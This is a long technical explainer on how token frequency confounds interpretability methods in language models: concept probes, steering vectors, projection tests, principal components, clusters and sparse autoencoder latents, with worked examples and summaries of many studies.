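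Even then, the size of log frequency's contribution would be hard to compare with that of a larger group of features, because log frequency is a single number and having more dimensions gives a group an advantage. In wav2vec2, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size when the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, and to about 29% with 10 dimensions. Comparing the same feature across models or layers is safer.

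A probe can use a feature that contributes little to the activations. In a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, the top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information, and phonetic features contributed very little. A decoding probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers better than chance. Frequency could likewise account for little of the activations and still help a concept probe.

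### Concreteness in word embeddings

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, tested whether concreteness affects the similarity between German word embeddings. For 40 nouns, they correlated the distances between embeddings with the differences in people's concreteness ratings. They then recalculated the correlation while controlling for differences in word frequency, length and spelling neighbourhood (how closely a word resembles others in spelling).

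| Embeddings | Correlation with concreteness | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| BERT base | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BERT large | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The controls barely changed the correlations. The GPT-2 correlation was not significant even without them, so the finding covers only the other four.

This is partly due to the design. The researchers chose eight concrete and eight abstract nouns that were similar in frequency, length and spelling neighbourhood, and eight common and eight rare nouns that were similar in concreteness. The remaining eight were typical of the group the words came from. Frequency and concreteness were therefore largely separate from the start, so the statistical control had little to remove.

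The control also cannot capture the extra similarity that Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found between common words, because it uses the difference in frequency between two words, which is about zero whether both are common or both are rare.

Iaia and colleagues also residualized the embeddings themselves. They fitted the regressions on several hundred other words, subtracted the predictions for the 40 nouns, and measured how well the remaining distances matched human judgments of which words are similar. Removing concreteness reduced the match by 20.6% on average. Removing frequency had a significant effect only in BERT large, and the change was less than 7.6%.

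The concreteness result held after controlling for frequency, but it concerns similarity rather than a direction. The BERT and GPT-2 vectors also came from the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, looked for a concreteness direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. They took the difference between the mean activations for sentences with nouns that people had rated very concrete and for sentences with nouns rated very abstract. Frequency could bias this direction, since concrete words tend to be slightly more common in English.

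Another of their experiments avoids most of this problem by using the same noun twice, as in "a broken window" and "a window of opportunity". They trained a small neural network to predict concreteness ratings from activations and applied it to 500 such pairs. On average, it gave higher scores to the literal uses than to the figurative ones, starting in the early layers. The noun's frequency can't explain that difference, though the frequency of the surrounding words could still vary. The experiment supports the claim that these models represent concreteness in context, but it doesn't show how much the difference-of-means direction reflects frequency.

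### Male associations of abstract words

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) used five word pairs, such as "he" and "she", to build a gender direction in each of 12 embedding and language models. They scored about 40,000 single words and 63,000 phrases on it. More abstract terms tended to have more male scores. The average correlation between male scores and concreteness was −0.085 for single words and −0.252 for phrases.

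A regression controlled for frequency by predicting each term's gender score from its concreteness and log frequency together. For phrases, the average coefficient on concreteness moved from −0.252 to −0.146, so the control removed about 42% of the association. For single words it hardly changed, from −0.085 to −0.091.

The single-word association was also negative on average within each fifth of the frequency range, from −0.065 to −0.127. This comparison is a useful check on the regression because it does not assume that frequency has a linear effect. Frequency therefore does not account for the association, although the association is weak and varies between models. In ConceptNet's embeddings it is positive.

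Frequency explained part of the finding for phrases. Adding controls for length, part of speech, emotional content and other properties brought the average to −0.106, close to the value for single words. Guilbeault and Desikan explain that abstract phrases tend to be longer, to contain rarer words and to be verb phrases, and that these properties are themselves related to the gender scores.

The control for phrases used the average log frequency of the words in the phrase. But some static models have a separate vector for a whole phrase, which may depend on the phrase's own frequency. The counts also came from film and television subtitles, while the 12 models were trained on various other kinds of text. If the resulting errors in the frequency estimates are random, the regression corrected too little, and better counts would reduce the phrase association further. With more than 50,000 phrases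 per model, even a small remaining effect of frequency could produce very small p-values.

The adjustment also left the gender axis unchanged, so the axis may still contain a frequency component like the one Valentini and colleagues found in static embeddings. The regression compares the scores of equally common words on that axis, but it does not show what those scores would be on an axis built from male and female words of equal frequency.

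## What steering tests can show about frequency

Matching, regression and erasure address what a direction detects in text. A steering test shows whether adding the direction changes the output, but any change could come from the direction's concept component, its frequency component or both.

Strong adjectives are usually the rarer ones, so in the two-direction example their difference of means would be $d = u - 1.2v$. Suppose a researcher adds $d$ just before the output matrix, where the row for token $w$ has an inner product of $c_w$ with $u$ and $0.5 f_w$ with $v$. The token's score then changes by

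$$c_w - 0.6 f_w.$$

Relative to a mild word that is ten times as common, a strong word's logit rises by 1 from the concept part and 0.6 from the frequency part. Together, these increases multiply the ratio of the strong word's probability to the mild word's by 5. The concept part alone would multiply it by 2.7, and the frequency part alone by 1.8. Steering with rarity alone would therefore also produce more strong adjectives.

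A failed steering test doesn't rule out the confound either, because a probe may detect the current token's frequency along a direction that has little effect on which token comes next.

### Which tokens a vector raises

A quick check is to multiply the steering vector by the output matrix, which gives one number, $E_w \cdot d$, for each token. The vector most strongly raises the tokens with the highest numbers. To look for a frequency effect, a researcher can plot these numbers against log frequency for the whole vocabulary. In the example, among tokens with the same concept score, the number would fall by 0.6 for each tenfold rise in frequency.

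Most models normalise the activation before applying the output matrix, so *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* does the same to the steering vector. The result is the same for $d$ and $2d$, so it shows which tokens the vector promotes but not how strong the effect will be. In three models, the target token's score had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with how much steering raised that token's probability.

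The reading is less reliable at earlier layers, because later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the output matrix. In Gemma-2-2B, applying the output matrix to activations from layers 0 to 15 never gave the right answer on any of five tasks. Yet on one of these tasks, continuing a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a small trained network could recover more than 90% of the answers at layer 5. The output matrix fails partly because the final normalisation does not suit earlier activations. A learned correction made answers readable 2 to 5 layers sooner, but still later than the trained network could recover them.

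The output matrix can also introduce a frequency bias. According to the same paper, this bias alone can produce an accuracy of 1% to 3%. A correlation with log frequency is therefore more convincing if random vectors at the same layer don't show it.

Lists of top tokens also depend heavily on the model. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they subtracted the mean activation for one set of stories from the mean for the other. The resulting vectors were related to one another in very similar ways in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But for the same concept, the top 20 words in two models had an overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) of only 0.028. The lists for "instant gratification" all include "immediate",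 along with word fragments and foreign words that differ between models. Some of these tokens are probably rare, but the researchers don't report their frequencies.

### Steering with frequency alone

The search for frequency directions in the embeddings of 20 models included a small steering test. The author added multiples of the frequency direction to GPT-2 small's final hidden state, just before the output matrix. For one prompt, the model's first token was normally "Paris". Pushing towards rare tokens changed it to "Cologne", while pushing towards common ones changed it to "London" and then to "New".

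The direction thus has the effect that its correlation with log frequency would predict, at least on this example. But the changes required very large multiples of the direction, much larger than for unrelated directions. The author concluded that the model uses the frequency direction relatively little.

There is another possible explanation. If the inner product of each output row with the frequency direction rose exactly in line with log frequency, steering would change the probabilities to

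$$P'(w \mid x) \propto P(w \mid x)\,p_w^{\gamma},$$

where $p_w$ is the token's share of the training text and $\gamma$ is proportional to the steering strength. Suppose that the model considers "Paris" four times as likely as "London", and that "London" is twice as common in the training text. These numbers are invented. The two cities become equally likely when $2^\gamma = 4$, so $\gamma$ has to be 2, which adds twice the full log frequency term to the scores. The push has to be large because the two names differ little in frequency, even if frequency matters a great deal to the model's predictions overall.

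The test also can't show how much the model's layers use the direction, because the intervention comes after the last layer. The size of the multiple depends partly on the lengths of the direction and the activation, so comparing multiples across directions is informative only if those lengths are similar.

Kobayashi and colleagues changed the frequency term differently, multiplying GPT-2's output bias, which favours common words, by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 during text generation. The table shows some of their results. Diversity is the average share of one- to four-word sequences that are distinct. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts human text, so lower is better.

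| Model | $\lambda$ | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |

In the larger models, weakening the bias made the text slightly more varied with almost no loss of quality, but in GPT-2 small it badly damaged the text. Reducing the bias too far also led to more proper nouns, repetition and ungrammatical sentences. The bias encodes frequency imperfectly, so frequency may not explain all of these effects. Still, a researcher could call the reversed bias a "creativity vector" and cite the more varied text as evidence that it worked.

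### Masking distinctive words

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether their concept vectors depend on particular words. The two stories in each pair share a setting and characters, but their vocabulary differs. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A classifier using only word counts separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986.

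For ten of the concept pairs, they found the 30 words most distinctive of each side, replaced them in all the stories with fillers such as "thing" and "place", and recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. At layer 21, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, and the other two had cosines of 0.91 and 0.78. Replacing 60 other words gave cosines of at least 0.98. Most of these vectors therefore depend little on their most distinctive words.

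The experiment does not test for a frequency component. It masks only words that appear in many more stories on one side than on the other, and a word found in only two or three stories can't show a large gap. So if one side uses many different rare words once or twice each, nearly all of them stay in the text. A cosine of 0.95 also allows for a substantial change. If masking had removed only a frequency component, that component would have had a cosine of 0.31 with the original vector.

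They also counted concept-related words in steered text. For each of 20 concept pairs, they chose the 20 words most overrepresented in the stories for the target concept, leaving out common function words. These words made up 1.87% of Qwen3-8B's unsteered responses. Steering raised their share to 2.26%, 2.83% and 3.99% when the added vector was a tenth, a quarter and half of the activations' typical length.

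Increased use of these words did not reliably mean better steering, and the correlation across concepts was only 0.36. Between the two highest steering strengths, the share of concept words rose by more than a percentage point, while the average steering score rose only from 1.33 to 1.35 out of 2.

Words typical of a concept are not necessarily rare. *LocUS* (2026), a steering method, uses word counts to choose the part of the output matrix it works with. It scores each word by

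$$p_S(w) \log \frac{p_S(w)}{p_D(w)},$$

where $p_S$ is the word's probability in text with the property and $p_D$ its probability in text without it. A word that occurs 1,000 times per million in the first kind of text and 500 in the second scores 30 times as high as one that occurs 10 times and once. The resulting list therefore favours common words, even after the method removes words such as "the". A rise in concept words could go with either a rise or a fall in average token frequency, and Scherbakov and colleagues did not measure which happened.

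### Projecting a direction out

Steering shows that adding a direction can produce a behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on that direction, a researcher can project the direction out of the activations and see whether the behaviour becomes less common.

In 2026, an independent researcher compared these tests on refusal and sycophancy, using directions from differences of means and logistic regression. Adding the direction changed the behaviour in every setting, but projecting it out often didn't. In Gemma-2, projecting out the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. The researcher then removed the main direction of variation within each class and computed the difference of means again. Projecting out this new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

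The proposed explanation is that the original direction contained a confound, such as formality or sentence length. This is plausible, and frequency could have been part of the confound, but the study did not measure it. The result also covers only two behaviours, and later layers may rebuild what a projection removes.

The two-direction example shows how removing a tilted direction can have unexpected effects. Take the original case, in which words with the concept are more common and $d = u + 1.2v$. Projecting out $d$ changes an activation's score on $u$ from $c$ to about

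$$0.59c - 0.98f,$$

apart from noise. More than half of the concept signal remains, so a behaviour that depends on it could survive. The score on $u$ now also depends on frequency, although it did not before. A tenfold rise in frequency lowers it by almost as much as the original gap between the classes. A change in behaviour after projection could therefore come from this disturbance.

Neither word masking nor this projection test isolates frequency.

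### A direct test

A more direct test would split the steering vector into a frequency part and a remainder, and steer with each.

1. Estimate the frequency direction $k$ at the steering layer, using ordinary text that is unrelated to the concept. It is the direction in which activations move on average as log frequency rises, scaled to length 1.
2. Split the steering vector into $d_f = (k^\top d)\,k$ and $d_r = d - d_f$.
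3. Rescale the whole vector, both parts and several random vectors to the same length, and steer with each at a range of strengths.
4. Compare the steered text with unsteered text from the same prompts, measuring both the intended behaviour and the mean log frequency of the generated tokens.

Models can encode the frequencies of the current token and the next token along different directions, so the frequency part may need to include both directions.

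The table shows what would happen in the example with $d = u - 1.2v$, whose length is 1.56. Each cell gives how many times as likely the first word becomes relative to the second.

| Vector, rescaled to length 1.56 | Strong word vs mild word ten times as common | Strong word vs equally common mild word | Rare word vs equally strong word ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
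| Frequency part | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Remainder | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

All three vectors seem to increase intensity in the first column alone. The other columns show differences between them, so the behavioural measure should include words or texts of equal frequency.

Without rescaling, a weak effect from one part might only mean that it was short. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a related problem when comparing models of different sizes. In the Qwen3 models, the length of an unscaled steering vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clean relation to model size. Steering with the same raw coefficient therefore pushed some models more than twice as hard as others, relative to the size of their activations. With this setup, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.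 There was no significant trend once they used

$$h' = h + s\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert},$$

where $s$ is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and $s$ for each model using concepts outside the test set. The effect also rose and then fell as steering became stronger, so a comparison at a single strength can be misleading.

Adding the parts at equal lengths shows how effective each one is at a given length, but not how much it contributes to the original vector's effect. To measure that contribution, the researcher should also add each part at its natural length, which in the example is 1.2 for the frequency part and 1 for the remainder.

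Steering tests need random vectors as a control because adding any large vector can change a model's behaviour. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B on prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests. Steering with safety-related vectors lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, but random vectors of the same length also lowered it, to 0.377.

Random vectors can be too weak a control. In the same model, the feed-forward networks in the middle layers opposed random directions more strongly than concept directions, and they generally opposed a direction less if activations varied more along it. A frequency direction along which activations vary greatly could therefore have more effect than a random direction of equal length. Directions with similar variance would be a fairer control.

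If concept words rise from 1.87% to 3.99% of the text and are ten times rarer than the words they replace, the mean base-10 log frequency falls by only about 0.02. A much larger fall would suggest that the vector makes rare tokens more likely in general. Repetition can also distort the average. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B at the highest strength, 17% of responses were highly repetitive when they steered towards the named concepts, and 47% when they steered towards the opposites. A researcher can avoid this distortion by keeping the text fixed and calculating the expected log frequency of the next token, $\sum_w P(w \mid x) \log p_w$, with and without steering.

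The results of steering tests are harder to interpret if the concept and frequency directions overlap. Removing the frequency part then also removes some of the concept, and steering with the frequency part may produce some of the intended behaviour because it includes some of the concept.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have split a concept vector into a frequency part and a remainder and steered with each. In the closest study, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models to call one software tool instead of another, for example a search engine instead of a weather service. The steering vector might work simply by raising the score of the tool's name, so they compared it with a direction built from the output weights of the tools' names.

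At the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many calls as the steering vector. In the middle layers of three models, the steering vector switched more calls than the output direction, and removing the part aligned with the output weights left most of its effect. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of 210 tool pairs. These results show that a steering vector can do more than raise the score of a particular word, but they don't show whether it also favours common or rare tokens. Repeating the experiment with a frequency direction in place of the output direction would test that.

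## Frequency in clusters, principal components and sparse autoencoder latents

A researcher who builds a steering vector from labelled examples can at least choose examples whose tokens are equally common. Clustering, principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders instead find structure in activations from ordinary text without labels, and the researcher then tries to work out what each feature means. These methods tend to find whatever varies most across the activations or occurs most often in the text. Token frequency can affect them in both ways, because log frequency varies widely in any text and a few very common tokens make up much of it.

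### Principal components

In the two-direction example, the first principal component is nearly parallel to the frequency direction. The covariance of all the words together shows why. With two classes of equal size, the gap $d = u + 1.2v$ between their means adds $dd^\top/4$ to the within-class covariance:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3.56 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 1.44 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 3.92 \end{pmatrix}.$$

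The angle $\theta$ between the first component and the frequency direction $v$ follows from

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.30}{3.92 - 1.25} = 0.22,$$

which gives about 6 degrees. Scores on the component have a correlation of 0.86 with log frequency and 0.33 with the class label.

Balancing the two lists makes this slightly worse. With no frequency gap, the variance is 3.56 along $v$ and 1.25 along $u$, and the first component is exactly $v$. The component's direction depends on the spread of frequencies across the whole dataset. In balanced lists, it would point along the concept only if the standard deviation of log frequency were below 0.25, meaning that a typical word's frequency is within a factor of 1.8 of the average.

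Rare concepts are even harder to find this way. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens express a concept, it adds $p(1-p)\Delta c^2$ to the variance. With $\Delta c = 1$, that is 0.25 when half of the tokens express the concept and about 0.01 when 1% do.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues trained static embeddings on shuffled text and found that the two largest components still closely followed frequency. For contextual activations, *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) plots tokens from two languages on the top two components and colours them by frequency. Common and rare tokens occupy visibly different regions, and the pattern disappears when the dominant directions are removed. The plot does not measure how strong the relation is, and multilingual BERT is an older model. In models with outlier dimensions, the first component may mostly reflect one of those dimensions.

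### Clusters

K-means clustering sorts activations into groups to minimize the total squared distance from each activation to its group's mean. With two groups, it tends to split the data along the first principal component. Splitting the example's words at the average score on that component would separate common from rare words with about 83% accuracy and the two concept classes with about 64%.

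In running text, k-means counts every occurrence of a token, so common tokens contribute many more terms to the total distance between points and their cluster centers. Giving these tokens their own clusters can therefore greatly reduce the total.

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* identifies isolated clusters in the activations of models such as BERT. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found that most clusters in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa included punctuation marks, and others included stop words such as "the" and "of". These tokens are among the most common in English, but they also have distinctive grammatical roles, so the clusters could reflect frequency, grammar or both.

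Rajaee and Pilehvar then removed the largest principal components from each cluster separately. In GPT-2, this raised the correlation between the model's sentence similarities and human judgments on one benchmark from 0.25 to 0.62, compared with 0.56 when they removed components computed from all the activations together.

At least some of the removed directions encoded something other than token frequency. The researchers compared occurrences of the same token, such as a full stop, in sentences with similar structures but different meanings. Before the removal, an occurrence's nearest neighbours came from sentences with the same structure more often than after it. The token was always the same, so its frequency cannot explain the difference.

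In BERT, verb tense also influenced how far apart two uses of a verb were. Two uses with the same meaning but different tenses were on average further apart (14.9) than two uses with the same tense but different meanings (14.2). Verb forms also differ in frequency, so this comparison does not fully separate the effects of tense and frequency.

*How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) reports that fine-tuning alters local structures, including those that encode token type or frequency. Researchers studying a fine-tuned model should therefore measure frequency effects in that model rather than in the original.

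### Activation density is not token frequency

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of directions:

$$\hat h = m + \sum_i z_i w_i.$$

Here $m$ is a constant vector, $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ is how active that latent is. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. It equals a token's frequency only if the latent is active on every occurrence of that token and nowhere else. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, a latent for "the" has a density of 5%. A latent that is active on 50,000 different tokens, each making up a millionth of the text, has the same density. Density therefore does not distinguish a latent that detects one very common token from a latent that detects many rare ones.

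Latents can have a word-like frequency distribution even when most of them don't represent particular words. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that search for documents. They counted how often each of the 32,768 latents was active in a large collection of documents, and the counts roughly followed a Zipfian distribution. Only about a third of the latents detected particular words, such as "bridge". Most of the others covered broad topics, such as archaeology. A language model labelled the latents, and a manual check of 500 labels found no disagreements.

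### Latents that reconstruct single tokens

An autoencoder's training loss is an average over the training text. If token $t$ makes up a share $p_t$ of the text and has an average reconstruction error of $e_t$, the total error is

$$\sum_t p_t e_t.$$

Reducing the error on a token that makes up 5% of the text lowers a sparse autoencoder's average training loss 5,000 times as much as the same reduction on a token that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. With a limited number of latents, training can therefore favour a latent for one common token over a latent for a concept expressed by many rare ones.

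*Tokenized SAEs*, a post about sparse autoencoders, reports that activations in the models it examines are very similar to those the model computes for the current token without the preceding text. Many latents in public autoencoders are active almost exclusively on one token. Reconstruction error also falls as token frequency rises, and a similar but weaker relation holds for common two-token sequences.

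This result is a correlation, and common tokens also differ from rare ones in other ways. A direct test would be to train a second autoencoder on a sample in which every token occurs equally often. If the imbalance in token frequency causes the relation between error and frequency, that relation should mostly disappear.

The proposed remedy is a lookup table with one learned vector $a_t$ for each token:

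$$\hat h = m + a_t + \sum_i z_i w_i.$$

The autoencoder then needs no latents to rebuild the part of an activation that depends only on the current token. Each $a_t$ starts at half the activation that the token produces on its own, and training adjusts it.

In GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table generally reached the same quality about eight times as fast. In three layers of Pythia 1.4B, the table reduced the damage reconstruction does to the model's predictions by 22% to 41%, although those training runs were short. In a blind review of 20 latents from each autoencoder, the average complexity rating on a five-point scale rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The sample was small, and the autoencoders with the table generally had more latents that were never active.

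The table should also absorb the current token's frequency. In the linear model, the frequency term $b f v$ is the same every time a token occurs, so $a_t$ can supply all of it. But the table can also absorb the part of a concept that belongs to the word itself, such as the strength of "gorgeous". The encoder still calculates the $z_i$ from the full activation, so a latent can respond to frequency even if it no longer has to reconstruct it.

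### Dense latents

Most latents are active on very few tokens, but some are active on more than 10%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these dense latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mainly in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They removed the dense latents' directions from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents, so the original ones reflected something in the model rather than an accident of training.

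They identified six kinds. The last column below gives possible links to token frequency, which are inferences rather than findings of the paper.

| Kind of dense latent | What it tracks | Possible link to token frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | None obvious |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage | None obvious |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate uncertainty | Uncertain predictions tend to be closer to corpus frequencies |
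| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Some initial letters are more common than others |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Function words such as "the" are very common |
| PCA | The first principal component | The component may encode frequency |

None of the six kinds is defined by token frequency, though the meaningful-word latents come closest. For many dense latents in the early layers, whether a token counted as a meaningful word predicted whether the latent was active, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Log frequency might predict this too, since function words are far more common than most nouns. But in one pair of opposite latents, one responded to meaningful words and the other to both function words and proper nouns. Proper nouns are often rare, so frequency alone does not fit this pair well.

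Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret the PCA latents, a pair of opposite latents that consistently reconstructed most of the first principal component. These latents are also worth checking, because it is not known whether that component follows token frequency in Gemma, as it appears to in multilingual BERT.

Their classification explains fewer than half of the dense latents, so some of the rest could track frequency. They found position latents by calculating the rank correlation between activations' scores on each latent's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Repeating this with the log frequency of the current token instead of distance would show which dense latents follow frequency.

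### A random dictionary with the same rarity weighting

When sparse latents perform well on a task, part of the success may come from how the method weights them. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested this with a method for finding the same item in two different systems, for example a theorem written in two proof languages. The method represents each item by its active latents and gives more weight to those that are active on few items:

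$$\text{weight}_i = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1 + n_i}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $n_i$ is the number on which latent $i$ is active. Rarity here is a property of latents in a particular collection, not of tokens in a training corpus.

To test whether the weighting alone was responsible, the researchers replaced the autoencoder with 131,072 random directions. They set a threshold so that about as many directions were active per token as in the real autoencoder (123 against 128 on average), and applied the same weighting. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-9B. Each score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so 1 is perfect. "Text only" is the best of three methods that compare words or letter sequences and also give rare ones more weight.

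| Task | Original activations | Text only | Random directions, weighted | Latents, unweighted | Latents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath proofs | 0.210 | 0.615 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light proofs | 0.539 | 0.741 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.468 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| YAGO to Wikidata categories | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
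| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.230 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

The weighted random directions did worse than the original activations on every task. The weighted latents beat them significantly in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. Without the weighting, the learned latents did worse than the original activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. Therefore, neither rarity weighting nor the learned latents explain the advantage by themselves.

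The random control matched the average number of active directions, but the median was only 50, and 11% of the directions were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

The text-only column is closer to a frequency baseline. Rare words and letter sequences are enough to match most of the Metamath proofs, and the latents add only 0.046 there. The latents add far more for Chinese and English terms, which share almost no text.

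Weighting matters because a few latents are active nearly everywhere. One of them, automatically labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, a large text collection. Weighting reduced the share of analysed correct matches in which this latent was among the five largest contributors from 99% to zero. A latent that is rare in general text can be active on almost every proof, and calculating the weights from activation density in the Pile instead of the collection being matched reduced the Metamath score from 0.661 to 0.190.

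### Misleading top examples

Researchers often interpret features found by an algorithm by reading the examples on which each feature is most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They took BERT's final-layer activation for each of about 625,000 sentences from four datasets, then read the ten sentences with the highest values on each coordinate they examined.

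The top sentences for coordinate 221 in the Quora dataset were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences described events on particular dates, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have given the coordinate a clear but wrong label. On average, a coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

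Random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for coordinates, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space and that nearby sentences within a region tend to be similar, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction will have something in common.

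A frequency direction could produce the same illusion. If a direction tracks rare words, its top examples might be drug names in medical articles, Latin phrases in court rulings and characters' names in novels. The examples from each kind of text would suggest a specific concept, and a researcher would notice that they are all rare words only by comparing them across texts.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each dataset into five groups by a coordinate's value and counted how often each of 915 fairly common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the token's count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of coordinate–token pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Some relations between directions and tokens are therefore general, but most depend on the dataset. A correlation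 between a feature and log frequency may also depend on the dataset, so it is worth measuring in several.

### Checking a discovered feature for frequency

A first check is the correlation between a feature's scores and the log frequency of the current token. This works for principal components, but it can miss a strong effect in a sparse latent. If a latent is either on or off, its correlation with log frequency is

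$$r = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s},$$

where $p$ is its density, $s$ is the standard deviation of log frequency, and $\Delta$ is the difference in mean log frequency between tokens with the latent on and off. Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, and those tokens are typically 100 times rarer than the others. With $s = 1$, the correlation is only 0.06 in size. It is better to compare the two frequency distributions directly.

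The next check is whether the feature still separates examples of its supposed concept from counterexamples among words of similar frequency. In the two-direction example, the first principal component classifies about 64% of all words correctly, so it might look like a weak concept direction. Among words of the same frequency, it classifies only 52% correctly, while the pure concept direction stays at 69%. Repeating the test in several frequency bins also shows whether the feature works only for common words.

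The feature should also respond to rare words for the same concept. A latent for praise that is active on "good" and "great" should also be active on "resplendent". Otherwise, it may represent a few common tokens instead of the concept. *Tokenized SAEs* tests for this by removing the text before a token and measuring how active the latent remains. If the token alone produces at least 90% of the latent's maximum activation, the latent probably depends mostly on that token.

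A praise latent can also fail on rare words because the autoencoder reconstructs rare tokens less accurately. To test for this, a researcher can train a linear probe for praise on the original activations, using frequency-matched words. If the probe recognises praise in new rare words while the latent stays inactive, the model's activations contain the information and the autoencoder has failed to capture it.
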